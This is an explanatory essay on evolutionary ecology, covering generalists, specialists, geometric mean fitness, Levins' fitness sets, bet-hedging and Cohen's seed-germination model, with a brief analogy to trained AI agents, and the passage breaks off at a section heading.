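# Generalist and specialist strategies in fluctuating environments, and what they suggest about trained agents

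## What are generalists and specialists, and what counts as a changing environment?

In ecology, a generalist does fairly well under many conditions, and a specialist does very well under a few and badly elsewhere. Most species fall somewhere between the two. Evolutionary ecologists ask whether natural selection favors generalists or specialists when conditions change. The modern theory dates from the 1960s, when the ecologist Richard Levins began comparing organisms by plotting how well each possible type performs in each environment. Biologists have since extended it to parents that produce several kinds of offspring and to organisms that adjust to the conditions they meet. Developers of artificial intelligence now train agents in many different settings, which raises a similar question about what kind of agent this training produces.

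### The koala and the raccoon

The koala is a familiar specialist. It eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, which are toxic or fatal to most other mammals, according to *Animal Age Affects the Gut Microbiota and Immune System in Captive Koalas*. Its body suits this diet. According to *Marsupial Gut Microbiome*, the koala has one of the largest hindguts of any known mammal, very slow digestion, which gives microbes time to break down the leaves, and liver enzymes that help it cope with their poisons.

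The raccoon is a generalist that eats plants, invertebrates and whatever people leave out, in a mix that shifts with the habitat and the season. Stope (2023), in *The Raccoon (Procyon lotor) as a Neozoon in Europe*, describes how this North American animal spread through forests, farmland and city suburbs over much of the continent after people released it in Germany in the 1930s. German hunters killed about 3,000 raccoons in 1995 and about 100,000 two decades later. Being a generalist is a matter of degree, though. Raccoons do not live in deserts or boreal forests, and they cannot colonise places where snow covers the ground for 30 per cent of the year or more.

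Whether a species counts as a generalist also depends on what one measures. The koala has a narrow diet, but its range covers about a million square kilometres, from the tropical forests of northern Queensland to the temperate coast of Victoria (*The Distribution and Abundance of an Island Population of Koalas (Phascolarctos cinereus)*). The presence of its food trees limits that range. The California thrasher, a bird, keeps to warm, moist places but eats almost anything. Bebber and Chaloner (2022) looked for a general pattern in *Specialists, generalists and the shape of the ecological niche in fungi*. Among 209 fungi and similar organisms that attack plants, the range of temperatures a species tolerates was almost unrelated to the range of plants it infects (a correlation of 0.14). Among 23 species of wood-decay fungi, tolerance of varied temperature and tolerance of varied moisture did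 go together (0.60). Bebber and Chaloner tentatively suggested that breadth carries over more readily between similar dimensions, such as two aspects of climate, than between unlike ones. Because a species can be a generalist in one dimension and a specialist in another, a description of it as a generalist needs to name the dimension.

### Types, fitness and trade-offs

Koalas and raccoons are species, but natural selection works mainly on differences within a population, so the theory needs terms for those differences. A genotype is the inherited type. A phenotype is the body and behaviour that the genotype produces, such as the koala's long hindgut. Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that a type leaves in a given environment, so a fit animal may still die childless by bad luck. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers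 of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute fitness, which is this number itself, from relative fitness, which states it in proportion to that of a reference type. Below, the reference is often the best type.

A specialist has high fitness in one environment and low fitness in others. A fixed generalist has a single, unchanging phenotype with fairly good fitness in several environments. Biologists usually assume trade-offs, where a gain in one environment comes with a loss in another, so no single type can be best everywhere and displace the rest. For example, a tadpole that stays longer in its pond becomes a larger frog with better prospects in a wet year, but in a dry year the pond may dry up first and kill it.

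Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, call a trade-off weak if intermediate types do fairly well in all conditions and strong if they do poorly in all of them. Suppose each of two specialists has a fitness of 10 in its own environment and 0 in the other. The trade-off is weak if a halfway type scores 7 in both environments, and strong if it scores 3 in both. It is unclear how common trade-offs are. Bebber and Chaloner judge that experiments and field data only weakly support a general trade-off between breadth and performance, and some models produce specialists without one.

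### How environments vary

An environment can vary within a generation or between generations. In individual-level variation, members of the same generation meet different environments. For example, seeds from one plant may blow into dry and damp patches, where some do well and others fail. In population-level variation, a whole generation meets the same environment, but the next may meet a different one, as when a drought year follows a wet one. Many biologists call these "spatial" and "temporal" variation, but Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prefer the more general labels because the distinction depends on whether members of a generation share the same environment.

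An organism's lifespan also affects what counts as a changing environment. Using a thirty-year record of sea temperatures off Norway, Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Life in fluctuating environments* that a harbour seal and a diatom (a single-celled alga) in that water experience different parts of the variation. A warm month is a short period in the seal's life but spans many generations of diatoms.

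How predictable a change is is a separate question from which members of a population it affects. Winter and drought can both affect every member at once, but winter comes on schedule, while a drought may give no warning. Bernhardt and colleagues describe two sources of predictability. One is regularity in a single variable, as when today's temperature resembles yesterday's or this July resembles last July. The other is a link between two variables. If a rise in water temperature tends to precede a fall in oxygen, a cell that senses the warming can switch to a metabolism that doesn't need oxygen before the shortage arrives, even though neither event is easy to foresee by itself. A cue is a signal like this, which indicates more or less reliably which environment an organism faces or will face. Day length is a common cue because it changes with the seasons. A cue is only as reliable as the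 link behind it, and an organism that keeps responding after the link has broken will prepare for conditions that do not come.

### Why growth multiplies

Individual-level and population-level variation have different effects because offspring have offspring, so growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Suppose a type doubles its numbers in good years and halves them in bad years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A population of 100 becomes 200 after a good year and returns to 100 after a bad one, so it has no net growth, even though the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its yearly growth factors is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, which would be growth of 25 per cent a year.

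The measure that gives the right answer is the geometric mean. For n generations with growth factors W₁ to Wₙ, it is

G = (W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₙ)^(1/n)

which for the two years above is the square root of 2 × 0.5, or exactly 1. Geometric mean fitness is the constant growth factor that would produce the same long-run growth as the actual run of good and bad generations. A single generation with a fitness of zero makes it zero, however splendid the other years were.

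Suppose the same good and bad conditions occur side by side, so that each year half the individuals land in good patches and half in bad ones. A hundred individuals leave 50 × 2 + 50 × 0.5 = 125, which is 25% growth every year. After ten years the type has multiplied more than ninefold, while the type in alternating years is back at its original size, even though each individual faces the same odds in both cases. The arithmetic mean gives the growth rate under individual-level variation, because good and bad luck average out within each generation. Under population-level variation everyone is lucky or unlucky together, so the geometric mean applies.

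The geometric mean falls as variation rises, even if the arithmetic mean stays the same. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares two lineages that both average 2.5 offspring per generation. One alternates between 2 and 3 and has 216 descendants after six generations. The other alternates between 1 and 4 and has 64. A common approximation is G ≈ μ − σ²/2μ, where G is the geometric mean, μ the arithmetic mean and σ² the variance. It gives 2.45 for the steadier lineage and 2.05 for the other, close to the true values of 2.449 and 2.

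Stearns found the earliest use of this reasoning in the work of the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who applied it to money. In Bernoulli's example, a merchant has goods worth 10,000 roubles on a ship bound for St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 roubles, and the insurer charges 800. A merchant who wants to maximise his ordinary average wealth should refuse the insurance. If he wants to maximise the geometric mean instead, he should buy it unless he has more than about 5,043 roubles besides the cargo. Insurance lowers his average return but helps him avoid ruin, and biologists later recognised the same trade-off in plants and animals.

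Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, explain that the geometric mean predicts the eventual winner in a very large population, but that in a small one the chance that a rare type takes over can be a better predictor. The eventual winner can also take a long time to prevail. In one model that they cite, the type with the higher long-run growth first goes through a long period in which it may well be close to extinction, and Stearns adds that risky types can sometimes stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations. According to *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, a lineage's geometric mean also does not measure its chance of surviving.

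### Four answers to change

A lineage in a changing environment can be a specialist, which does very well in the conditions that suit it and poorly in others. It can be a fixed generalist, which gets by in all conditions with one phenotype. It can be a diversified hedger, a genotype that produces a mixture of specialised offspring whatever the conditions, so that some of them suit whichever year arrives. Or it can respond to cues through phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, expect plasticity to evolve where a signal predicts the conditions, and hedging where no signal does.

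Bet-hedging means accepting lower average fitness within a generation in return for less variation between generations. One form is producing a mixture of offspring, and another is being a fixed generalist, whose fitness varies less but is lower on average. Starrfelt and Kokko analyze an example from Seger and Brockmann in which an annual plant faces wet or dry years with equal probability. None of the four genotypes can use a cue to predict which kind of year is coming.

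| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Fixed generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified hedger | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean fitness and the fixed generalist the lowest. The two specialists have the lowest geometric means, and the diversified hedger has the highest, so it does best in the long run. The hedger makes 44 per cent of its offspring dry-year plants and the rest wet-year plants, so its fitness in a dry year is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.776. This is an arithmetic mean because both kinds of offspring live through the same year. Fitness multiplies across years, so the long-run average is a geometric mean. The hedger's advantage over the generalist is only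 about 1 per cent a generation, and modest changes in the numbers would reverse the order. A plastic plant with a perfect forecast and no fitness penalty for plasticity would have a fitness of 1 every year and outperform all four strategies.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues describe the fixed generalist and the diversified hedger as "two different ways of being a generalist". A fixed generalist is broad as an individual, while a diversified hedger is a genotype that is broad only across all its offspring, each of which is narrow.

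### Two questions about trained agents

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called reward. The training shapes the agent's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. By analogy with the biology, we can ask whether varying the settings in which an agent trains will make its policy broad, and whether the agent will also come to keep its options open. None of the biologists above draws this comparison between organisms and software, and training may differ from natural selection in ways that make it invalid.

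Breadth is how many settings an agent can handle, while option-preserving behaviour means choosing actions within a setting that leave many later outcomes within reach. An organism or a program can have one without the other. A fixed generalist is broad, but its phenotype is settled for life, so it keeps no options open. The annual plant that Smith and colleagues model is narrow, because its germinating seeds produce offspring only in good years, but a seed that stays dormant through a drought can still germinate in a better year. Similarly, a program that translates forty languages is broad but has no need to preserve options, while a chess program that favours positions with many available moves keeps options open in the one game it can play. The theorems about power-seeking in AI concern option-preserving behaviour, so evidence that varied training produces capable all-rounders would not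 by itself show that it produces agents that avoid commitment or gather resources for later use.

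## When does Levins' theory predict a generalist?

Nearly every environment varies, and generalists can live in a wider range of conditions than specialists, so it is puzzling that they have not displaced specialists. This puzzle motivated Levins' early work, according to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a 2020 review of the range of hosts that pathogens infect. Levins reasoned that adapting to one environment must reduce fitness in others. Whether a generalist wins depends on how sharply fitness falls and on how the environment varies. Levins published a graphical method for working this out in 1962 and extended it in a 1968 book, *Evolution in Changing Environments*. In a constant environment, selection can approach a single best phenotype. *A strategy to what end?*, a history of Levins' research programme, points out that a changing environment has no single point to optimise to.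 The theory therefore needs a way to compare compromises.

### Drawing the fitness set

The fitness set is a plot of every achievable phenotype by its fitness in each environment. With two environments, each phenotype is a point, with its fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and its fitness in the other on the vertical axis.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues draw a fitness set for the pond tadpoles described earlier. In their model, a tadpole can turn into a frog from day 16 onward. Ponds last 36 days on average in dry years and 56 days in wet years, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 days. Under their formula, a tadpole that changes on day 34 has a fitness of about 1.12 in dry years and 1.50 in wet years. One that waits until day 48 has a fitness of 2.42 in wet years and practically zero in dry years, because its pond has almost certainly dried up. A tadpole that compromises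 on day 40 has a fitness of 0.18 in dry years and 1.99 in wet years. On a straight line between the day-34 and day-48 tadpoles, a dry-year fitness of 0.18 corresponds to a wet-year fitness of 2.27 rather than 1.99, so the day-40 tadpole lies well inside the line.

Levins calls a fitness set convex if its outer edge bulges away from the origin everywhere, and concave if the edge has a dent, as it does around the 40-day tadpole. Weak trade-offs produce convex sets, and strong ones produce concave sets. Levins (1966) explains in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that the shape depends on how much the environments differ relative to a single phenotype's tolerance. If the environments are similar, a type between the two optima does nearly as well in each as the specialist, and the set is convex. As the environments diverge, the intermediate type falls further below the specialist's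 fitness in each, and the set becomes concave.

Fairly small changes can turn one shape into the other. When Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues double the spread in how long individual ponds last within a year, the dent disappears. Some ponds now last well into a dry year, so a tadpole that waits a little too long has a reasonable chance of surviving, and a compromise does better than before.

### Finding the best type

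The fitness set shows which phenotypes are possible, but to rank them we also need to know how success in one environment counts against failure in the other. Levins called the rule for combining them the adaptive function. If a share p of conditions is environment 1 and the rest is environment 2, and a phenotype has fitnesses W₁ and W₂ there, the rule for individual-level variation is

A = pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂

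and the rule for population-level variation is

A = W₁^p × W₂^(1−p)

These are the arithmetic and geometric means, weighted by how common each environment is. Points with the same value of A form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map. The best phenotype is the point in the fitness set that lies on the highest contour.

Under individual-level variation the contours are straight lines, because a unit of fitness gained in one environment always makes up for a fixed loss in the other. If the two environments are equally common, (5, 5), (8, 2) and (10, 0) lie on one contour. Under population-level variation the contours are curves that bend towards the origin. For example, (4, 4), (8, 2) and (16, 1) lie on one contour because each pair multiplies to 16. If a type's fitness halves in one environment, it must double in the other for the type to stay on the same contour.

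On a convex set, the highest contour can touch the bulge whether it is straight or curved, so a generalist can win in either case. On a concave set, the highest straight contour touches the ends of the dent, where the specialists are, while a curved one can touch the set inside the dent. Suppose again that two specialists each have a fitness of 10 in their own environment and 0 in the other. Under the arithmetic mean, which gives straight contours, the specialists score 5, so a halfway type with a fitness of 7 in both environments beats them and one with a fitness of 3 loses. Under the geometric mean, which gives curved contours, the specialists score 0, so both halfway types beat them.

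These comparisons are between single phenotypes. A mixture of phenotypes can do better than any of them, but only if the trade-off is strong and the variation is at the population level. (Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues write at one point that mixtures are never optimal under population-level variation. This is a slip for individual-level variation, as the caption to their diagram makes clear.)

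### Two environments and one trait

Suppose a trait such as body size can take any value z. Two environments are equally common, and the best value is −d in one and +d in the other. Fitness declines with distance from the optimum as exp(−distance²/2), a bell curve with a width (standard deviation) of 1, so the two optima are 2d widths apart. The middle type, at z = 0, has the same fitness in both environments, so its arithmetic and geometric mean fitness are equal. A specialist has z = −d or z = +d.

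| d | Middle type, either mean | Specialist, arithmetic mean | Specialist, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.018 |

When the optima are close together (d = 0.5), the middle type has higher arithmetic and geometric mean fitness than the specialist. When they are far apart (d = 2), the specialist has nearly four times the middle type's arithmetic mean fitness but less than a seventh of its geometric mean. If a perfectly adapted individual leaves ten offspring a year, the middle type leaves 1.35, so its numbers grow. Under population-level variation, the specialist's long-run growth factor is 0.18, so its lineage soon dies out.

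The arithmetic mean fitness of a type at z works out as

exp(−(z² + d²)/2) × cosh(zd)

where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. As a type moves away from the middle, the exponential term shrinks and the cosh term grows. For small z, the logarithm of the whole expression is approximately −d²/2 + (d² − 1)z²/2. If d is greater than 1, the last term is positive and a small step towards either optimum raises fitness, so the middle type cannot be the best. If d is at most 1, the exponential term dominates at every distance from the middle, and the middle type wins. This is also the value at which the fitness set changes shape: it is convex for d up to 1 and has a dent for any larger d.

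The geometric mean fitness of the same type is

exp(−(z² + d²)/2)

which has no cosh term. It is always highest at z = 0, so the middle type beats every other single phenotype however far apart the environments are.

Under the arithmetic mean, the best types move gradually from the middle towards the optima as d rises above 1. At d = 1.2 they are specialists at about −1.0 and +1.0, still slightly towards the middle, and by d = 2 they are practically on the optima. Between d = 1 and about 1.10, the middle type beats a full specialist but loses to types partway between the two.

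The best type also depends on how often each environment occurs. Suppose the environment with its optimum at −d makes up 60 per cent of conditions instead of half. At d = 0.5, the type with the highest arithmetic mean shifts from 0 to −0.13. At d = 2, the two specialists are tied at even frequencies, but the specialist at −2 is best when the share is 60 per cent, and the specialist at +2 is best when it is 40 per cent. Under the geometric mean, the best type is the average of the two optima weighted by their frequencies, so at d = 2 a 60 per cent share moves it only from 0 to −0.4.

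The generalist always wins under the geometric mean partly because fitness follows a bell curve. With a bell curve, doubling the distance from the optimum quadruples the loss in log fitness, so avoiding large errors is an advantage. Suppose instead that fitness is 1/(1 + distance²), which falls off much more slowly far from the optimum. At d = 2, the middle type then scores 0.20 in both environments. A specialist scores 1 in one and 0.06 in the other, so its geometric mean is higher, at 0.24. Population-level variation makes a generalist more likely to win, but a specialist can still win if its bad years are not much worse than the generalist's.

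### Fine and coarse grain

Levins classified environments by their grain, which is the size of their patches relative to how an organism lives. In a fine-grained environment, each individual passes through many patches of every kind, while in a coarse-grained one it spends the relevant part of its life in one kind of patch. A patchwork of woods and meadows may be fine-grained for a fox that crosses all of it in a night and coarse-grained for an aphid that never leaves its plant.

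The 1962 paper did not distinguish fine from coarse grain, and used straight contours for all variation in space. In 1966 Levins kept the straight contours for fine grain but used curved ones for coarse grain as well as for variation in time. He argued that an organism experiences a fine-grained environment as an average, but a coarse-grained one as a set of alternatives, and therefore as uncertain. He concluded that uncertain environments lead to broad niches, while diverse but certain environments lead to specialisation.

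Grain alone does not determine which mean applies, because it describes only what one individual encounters in its lifetime, not what the rest of its generation encounters. If seeds fall at random on two kinds of soil, each seed spends its life on one of them, so the environment is coarse-grained. But if the plants from both soils contribute freely to one population, the variation is still at the individual level, so the arithmetic mean applies.

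### When breadth itself can evolve

In the example with two optima, every phenotype has an equally wide bell curve, and the generalist is the one in the middle. Real organisms also differ in how quickly their fitness falls as conditions move away from their optimum. Levins treated this in a second model, in which an organism divides a fixed total amount of fitness among environments, and fitness assigned to one environment contributes nothing in any other.

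Suppose three environments have frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and a type has a total fitness of 1 to distribute among them. Under the arithmetic mean, putting everything into the most common environment is best and gives 0.5, while spreading fitness in proportion to the frequencies gives only 0.38. Under the geometric mean, putting everything into one environment gives 0, an even three-way split gives 0.333, and the proportional spread gives the maximum, 0.357. The best type under the geometric mean is therefore broader when conditions are spread more evenly over many environments.

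The fitness set and this second model simplify nature in different ways, but both predict that uncertainty over time favours breadth. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he gave more weight to conclusions that held in different models.

In *Environmental Tolerance*, Lynch and Gabriel (1987) developed the idea for a continuous condition such as temperature. Their model describes each genotype by a tolerance curve, which plots its fitness across conditions. The curve is bell-shaped, and both the position of its peak and its breadth can evolve. The area under the curve stays constant, so doubling its breadth halves its height.

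Lynch and Gabriel separated three kinds of variation: among the places where members of a generation live, over time within a lifetime, and between generations. They assumed that fitness multiplies over the course of a life, as daily chances of survival do. If conditions vary only over time, with a variance of σ², the logarithm of long-run fitness for a well-centred curve with a breadth of b is, apart from a constant,

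−ln(b) − σ²/(2b²)

The first term lowers fitness as breadth increases, and the second lowers it when conditions fall outside the organism's range. Their sum is highest when b = σ, so the best breadth equals the standard deviation of the conditions. If the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the best tolerance curve also has a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

Variation among places alone does not favour breadth in this model. With no variation over time, the best genotype is the narrowest possible specialist on average conditions, even though many of its members live in places that do not suit them. In the fitness-set model, by contrast, a middle type could win in similar environments under the arithmetic mean. Phenotypes in that model could not become narrower in exchange for a higher peak, while in Lynch and Gabriel's they can. Variation among places can increase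 the best breadth if conditions also vary within a lifetime. It can also reduce the effect of variation between generations, because even in an extreme year some individuals live in places that remain tolerable.

### Variation within a lifetime

Lynch and Gabriel found that variation within a lifetime favours generalists at least as strongly as variation between generations does. Gilchrist (1995), in *Specialists and Generalists in Changing Environments*, modelled how performance depends on temperature and reached a different conclusion. A 2021 review, *Shifts in the relative fitness contributions of fecundity and survival*, explains that Gilchrist added up fitness over a lifetime, which favours thermal specialists, whereas Lynch and Gabriel multiplied it, which favours thermal generalists.

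Suppose an insect spends half its life in warm weather and half in cool weather. A specialist performs at 1.0 in the warm half and 0.1 in the cool half, and a generalist performs at 0.5 in both. If performance is the number of eggs laid, in hundreds, the specialist lays 110 eggs and the generalist 100. If performance is the chance of surviving each half, the specialist has a 0.10 chance of surviving both and the generalist has a 0.25 chance. Eggs laid in the warm half can make up for laying few in the cool half, but a high chance of surviving the warm half doesn't help an insect that dies in the cool half.

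Growth always multiplies between generations, so there is no such choice there. Gilchrist's model therefore predicts generalists when most of the variation is between generations. *Generalists and specialists along a latitudinal transect* (2012), a study of six damselfly species, gives the matching prediction from theory, which expects specialists when conditions vary little within a generation, or when variation among generations is small relative to variation within them.

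Seasons change within the lifetime of a long-lived animal but between generations of a short-lived one, so the same weather can favour a generalist in one species and a specialist in another. Amarasekare and Johnson (2017) cite Gilchrist's model as predicting that larger seasonal fluctuations can select for a wider response to temperature. But a long-lived animal may do best to specialise on the productive season if it can survive the rest of the year and most of its seasonal losses are in growth and egg production.

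This also complicates Levins' account of grain. Lynch and Gabriel point out that an animal moving through a fine-grained environment experiences differences between places as changes over time. In their model fitness multiplies over time, so fine grain favours generalists. In Levins' model the benefits of each patch add up, so fine grain favours specialists whenever the set is concave enough. The outcome for a real species therefore depends on whether poor patches mainly slow its reproduction or kill it. The 2021 review suggests that this may vary even within a species. Reproduction tends to accumulate over long periods of ordinary conditions, while survival can depend on a few extreme days. According to the review, limits on reproduction should matter more at the cold edge of a species' range, and limits on survival should matter more at the warm edge.

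### When one optimum keeps moving

Levins' diagrams assume a fixed pair of environments. In *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025) asked what happens if one environment changes steadily, as when summers grow hotter while winters stay the same. In their model, each environment has a bell-shaped fitness curve, and one optimum stays fixed while the other moves away at a constant speed. The population encounters both environments on time scales much shorter than a generation, so the contours are straight.

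At first the two curves overlap, the fitness set is convex, and the best type is a generalist between the optima. As the optima move apart, the set becomes concave and the best type switches to a specialist. If the environments are equally common and their curves equally wide, the switch begins when the optima are two widths apart, as in the example above. If both curves are 10 units wide and the optima start at the same place, with one moving away at 0.1 units a generation, the switch begins after 200 generations.

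Which specialist wins depends on how common each environment is. Once the optima are far apart, each specialist has almost no success in the other's environment, so the winner is the one with the larger product of curve height and environment frequency. If the curves are equally high, the specialist for the environment with the fixed optimum wins whenever that environment makes up more than half of conditions. The best type can therefore follow the moving optimum for a while and then return almost to where it started.

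Chaturvedi and Chatterjee then simulated asexual populations that adapt toward the best type by mutation. Populations that follow the moving environment die out if it moves too fast, as earlier models with a single environment had shown. Those that die out soonest are the ones for which the stationary environment is almost common enough for the best type to end up specializing in it, rather than the ones that depend most on the moving environment. These populations remain generalists longest, and then the best type changes abruptly. In a narrow range of cases, a population that would survive fast change dies out under slower change, because it spends more generations adapting away from the stationary optimum before that optimum becomes the best again.

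The switch from generalist to specialist follows directly from the geometry, but the extinctions caused by sudden jumps depend on how the simulations assign fitness. They score each individual by its distance from the computed best type instead of by its fitness in the two environments. When the best type jumps from one peak to another, the two peaks are equally high, so a population on the old peak would lose nothing under the original fitness curves. Under the simulations' rule, it suddenly becomes badly adapted. The simulations also do not fully count the offspring that a specialist on the stationary environment loses in the moving one. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee acknowledge that these losses would affect survival if fecundity is low.

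The switch to a specialist depends on individuals in the same generation meeting different environments. If whole generations met one environment or the other, and fitness followed bell curves, the single phenotype with the highest geometric mean fitness would always be the weighted average of the two optima. As the optima moved apart, this phenotype would shift gradually and lose fitness, but it would never become a specialist.

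### What the method assumes

All these models assume a trade-off without explaining where it comes from. *The problem of mediocre generalists* notes that Levins imposed one without specifying a mechanism, although the models fit best with cases in which the same trait or gene helps in one environment and harms in another. The assumption remains common in work on temperature. *Environmental Stochasticity Drives Adaptation to Cooler Thermal Optima in Competition* reports that a trade-off between the breadth and height of a tolerance curve can drive the evolution of both specialists and generalists. Lynch and Gabriel concede that a fixed trade-off is not fully realistic. A mutation may sometimes raise fitness in every environment, and a lineage that carries it can displace one with a better breadth. If such mutations are much more common than those that change the breadth or the position of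 the peak, natural populations may often appear badly adapted by the model's standard.

The basic method also assumes that a phenotype's fitness does not depend on what other organisms are doing. In nature, a way of life may become less rewarding as more organisms adopt it, which gives rare types an advantage. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that finding the best type in isolation cannot generally predict the outcome in such cases, though later work has extended fitness sets to include them. The method also assumes that the phenotype is fixed for life. An organism that could adjust to each environment might do well in both, which would make the fitness set more convex and weaken the trade-off.

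Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues also assume that each individual lives for one generation and that each generation meets one kind of year, drawn independently of the last. Even if good years come in runs, the long-run average of log fitness still gives the growth rate of a population without age groups or other structure, as long as the frequencies of the different kinds of year settle down over time. A long reproductive life matters more than runs of good years, because an animal that breeds in many seasons averages over good and bad ones, which reduces the variation between generations.

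Finally, the method identifies the best phenotype but doesn't show that a population will reach it. Inheritance may make some combinations impossible, and mutation may not supply the right types. Levins therefore made a weaker claim, that populations in different environments will differ in the same direction as their optima do. In his 1966 paper, he defended this approach as deliberately sacrificing precision for realism and generality. On this view, a biologist can use a fitness set to predict that a species from a less certain climate will have a broader niche than a relative from a steadier one, but would need to measure fitness in each environment to predict how much broader.

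## When does it pay to hedge, and do organisms do it?

Levins' method ranks single phenotypes, but a diversified hedger produces more than one, and a chance event in development determines which one each offspring gets. Biologists understand the theory of such hedging fairly well but have had much more trouble showing that real organisms hedge.

### The extended fitness set

In any one year, a hedger's fitness is the ordinary average of its offspring's fitnesses. If half its offspring have a fitness of 10 in dry years and 0 in wet years, and the other half have the reverse, the genotype has a fitness of 5 in both. On Levins' plot, these averages lie on the straight line between the two phenotypes, and the share of each kind of offspring determines where on the line the genotype falls. The extended fitness set is the original set plus every point that a mixture can reach. On a convex set,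 the lines between phenotypes stay inside the set, so mixtures add nothing useful. On a concave set, a line can cross the gap where the boundary curves inward, which lets a mixture reach points that no single phenotype reaches.

Under individual-level variation, a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two components, because its score is the average of theirs. Under population-level variation the contours curve, and the highest one may touch the line joining the two components somewhere between its ends, in which case a mixture scores higher than either component.

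In the earlier example with two optima, a full specialist at d = 2 has a fitness of 1 in its own environment and about 0.0003 in the other. A genotype that hedges by producing equal numbers of the two specialists therefore has a fitness of 0.50 in every generation, compared with 0.135 for the fixed generalist in the middle. If a perfectly adapted individual leaves ten offspring, one hedger has over 3,000 descendants after five generations and one generalist has four or five. The hedger's fitness equals the arithmetic mean fitness of a specialist because producing both kinds at once averages over the two environments within each generation, as if they occurred side by side.

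Mixing does better than producing a single type once d exceeds 1, the value at which the dent appears. Just above that value, the best mixture contains types partway to the optima instead of full specialists. At d = 1.2, for example, equal numbers of offspring at −1 and +1 give a fitness of 0.53 every generation, while the middle type has 0.49. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier theory on continuous traits such as body size, in which varied offspring are favoured once the variance of the optimum exceeds the squared width of the fitness curve. In the two-optimum example the variance is d² and the width is 1, so this is the same threshold. Below it, selection favours genotypes that suppress random differences among their offspring.

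Levins first suggested that a population could gain from containing a mixture of genotypes. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain why the argument works better for a single genotype that produces varied offspring. If plants suited to dry years and plants suited to wet years carry different genes, selection shifts their proportions after every year and does not generally settle on the mixture with the fastest long-run growth. If both kinds carry the same genes, a dry year may kill most of the wet-year plants, but the surviving dry-year plants still produce both kinds.

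### Seeds, gamblers and the long run

For a genotype that produces phenotype x with probability gₓ, the long-run growth rate is

r = Σₖ pₖ log(Σₓ gₓ fₓₖ)

where pₖ is the frequency of environment k and fₓₖ is the fitness of phenotype x in it. The inner sum averages over offspring that live through the same year. The logarithm and the outer sum then average over years, so that e^r is the genotype's geometric mean fitness. The order matters. Taking logarithms before averaging over the offspring would treat each phenotype as a separate lineage, and a single phenotype with zero fitness in some year would wipe out the whole score.

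Dan Cohen applied this reasoning in 1966 to annual plants in deserts. A seed that germinates in a good year produces many new seeds, while one that germinates in a bad year dies without producing any. A seed that stays dormant produces nothing that year but may survive in the soil. Cohen asked what fraction of a plant's seeds should germinate each year when the seeds have no cue to whether the year will be good or bad.

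Suppose good years have probability p, each germinating seed leaves Y seeds in a good year, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability s. If a fraction g germinates, the growth rate is

r = p log(gY + (1 − g)s) + (1 − p) log((1 − g)s)

and, provided that pY is greater than s, the fraction that maximises it is

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s)

Cohen's best-known result is that the best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is almost equal to the chance of a good year, provided a good year's harvest far exceeds what the dormant seeds add. For example, if 60 per cent of years are good, 90 per cent of dormant seeds survive, and a successful plant leaves 100 seeds, the best fraction is 0.596. If the plant leaves only 5 seeds, the best fraction falls to 0.51.

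The smaller harvest means that hedging lowers average fitness. A genotype whose seeds all germinate at once has an arithmetic mean fitness of 0.6 × 5 = 3, but its geometric mean is zero because the first bad year leaves no seeds. At the best germination fraction, the arithmetic mean drops by a third, to about 1.98, but the geometric mean rises to about 1.39, so the lineage grows by about 39 per cent a year over the long run instead of dying out.

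Ten years before Cohen, John Kelly found the same rule for gamblers while working on information theory. Suppose a gambler divides his whole fortune among the horses in every race and carries the winnings forward to the next. If one horse wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, his fortune grows fastest in the long run if he always stakes 60 per cent of it on the first and 40 per cent on the second. The payouts do not affect the best division. A winning stake multiplies his fortune by the share staked times the payout, and the logarithm of that product is the log of the share plus the log of the payout. The log of the payout is the same however he divides his fortune.

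The same holds for a genotype if each phenotype survives in only one environment. If dry-year plants leave 50 seeds in dry years and wet-year plants leave 5 in wet years, the best genotype still produces the two types in proportion to how often each kind of year occurs. Maximising the arithmetic average would mean producing only dry-year plants unless dry years were very rare.

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues also derive how much a genotype loses by hedging in the wrong proportions. If it commits a share sₖ of its offspring to environment k, its growth rate falls short of the best by

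Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/sₖ)

a quantity that information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When 60 per cent of years are good and the simple matching rule holds, a plant that germinates 55 per cent of its seeds grows only about half a per cent more slowly per generation than the best hedger. One that germinates 90 per cent grows about 27 per cent more slowly. Selection therefore acts strongly against serious errors and weakly against small ones, so a natural population may sit some way from the predicted optimum for a long time.

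### Tadpoles that leave the pond early or late

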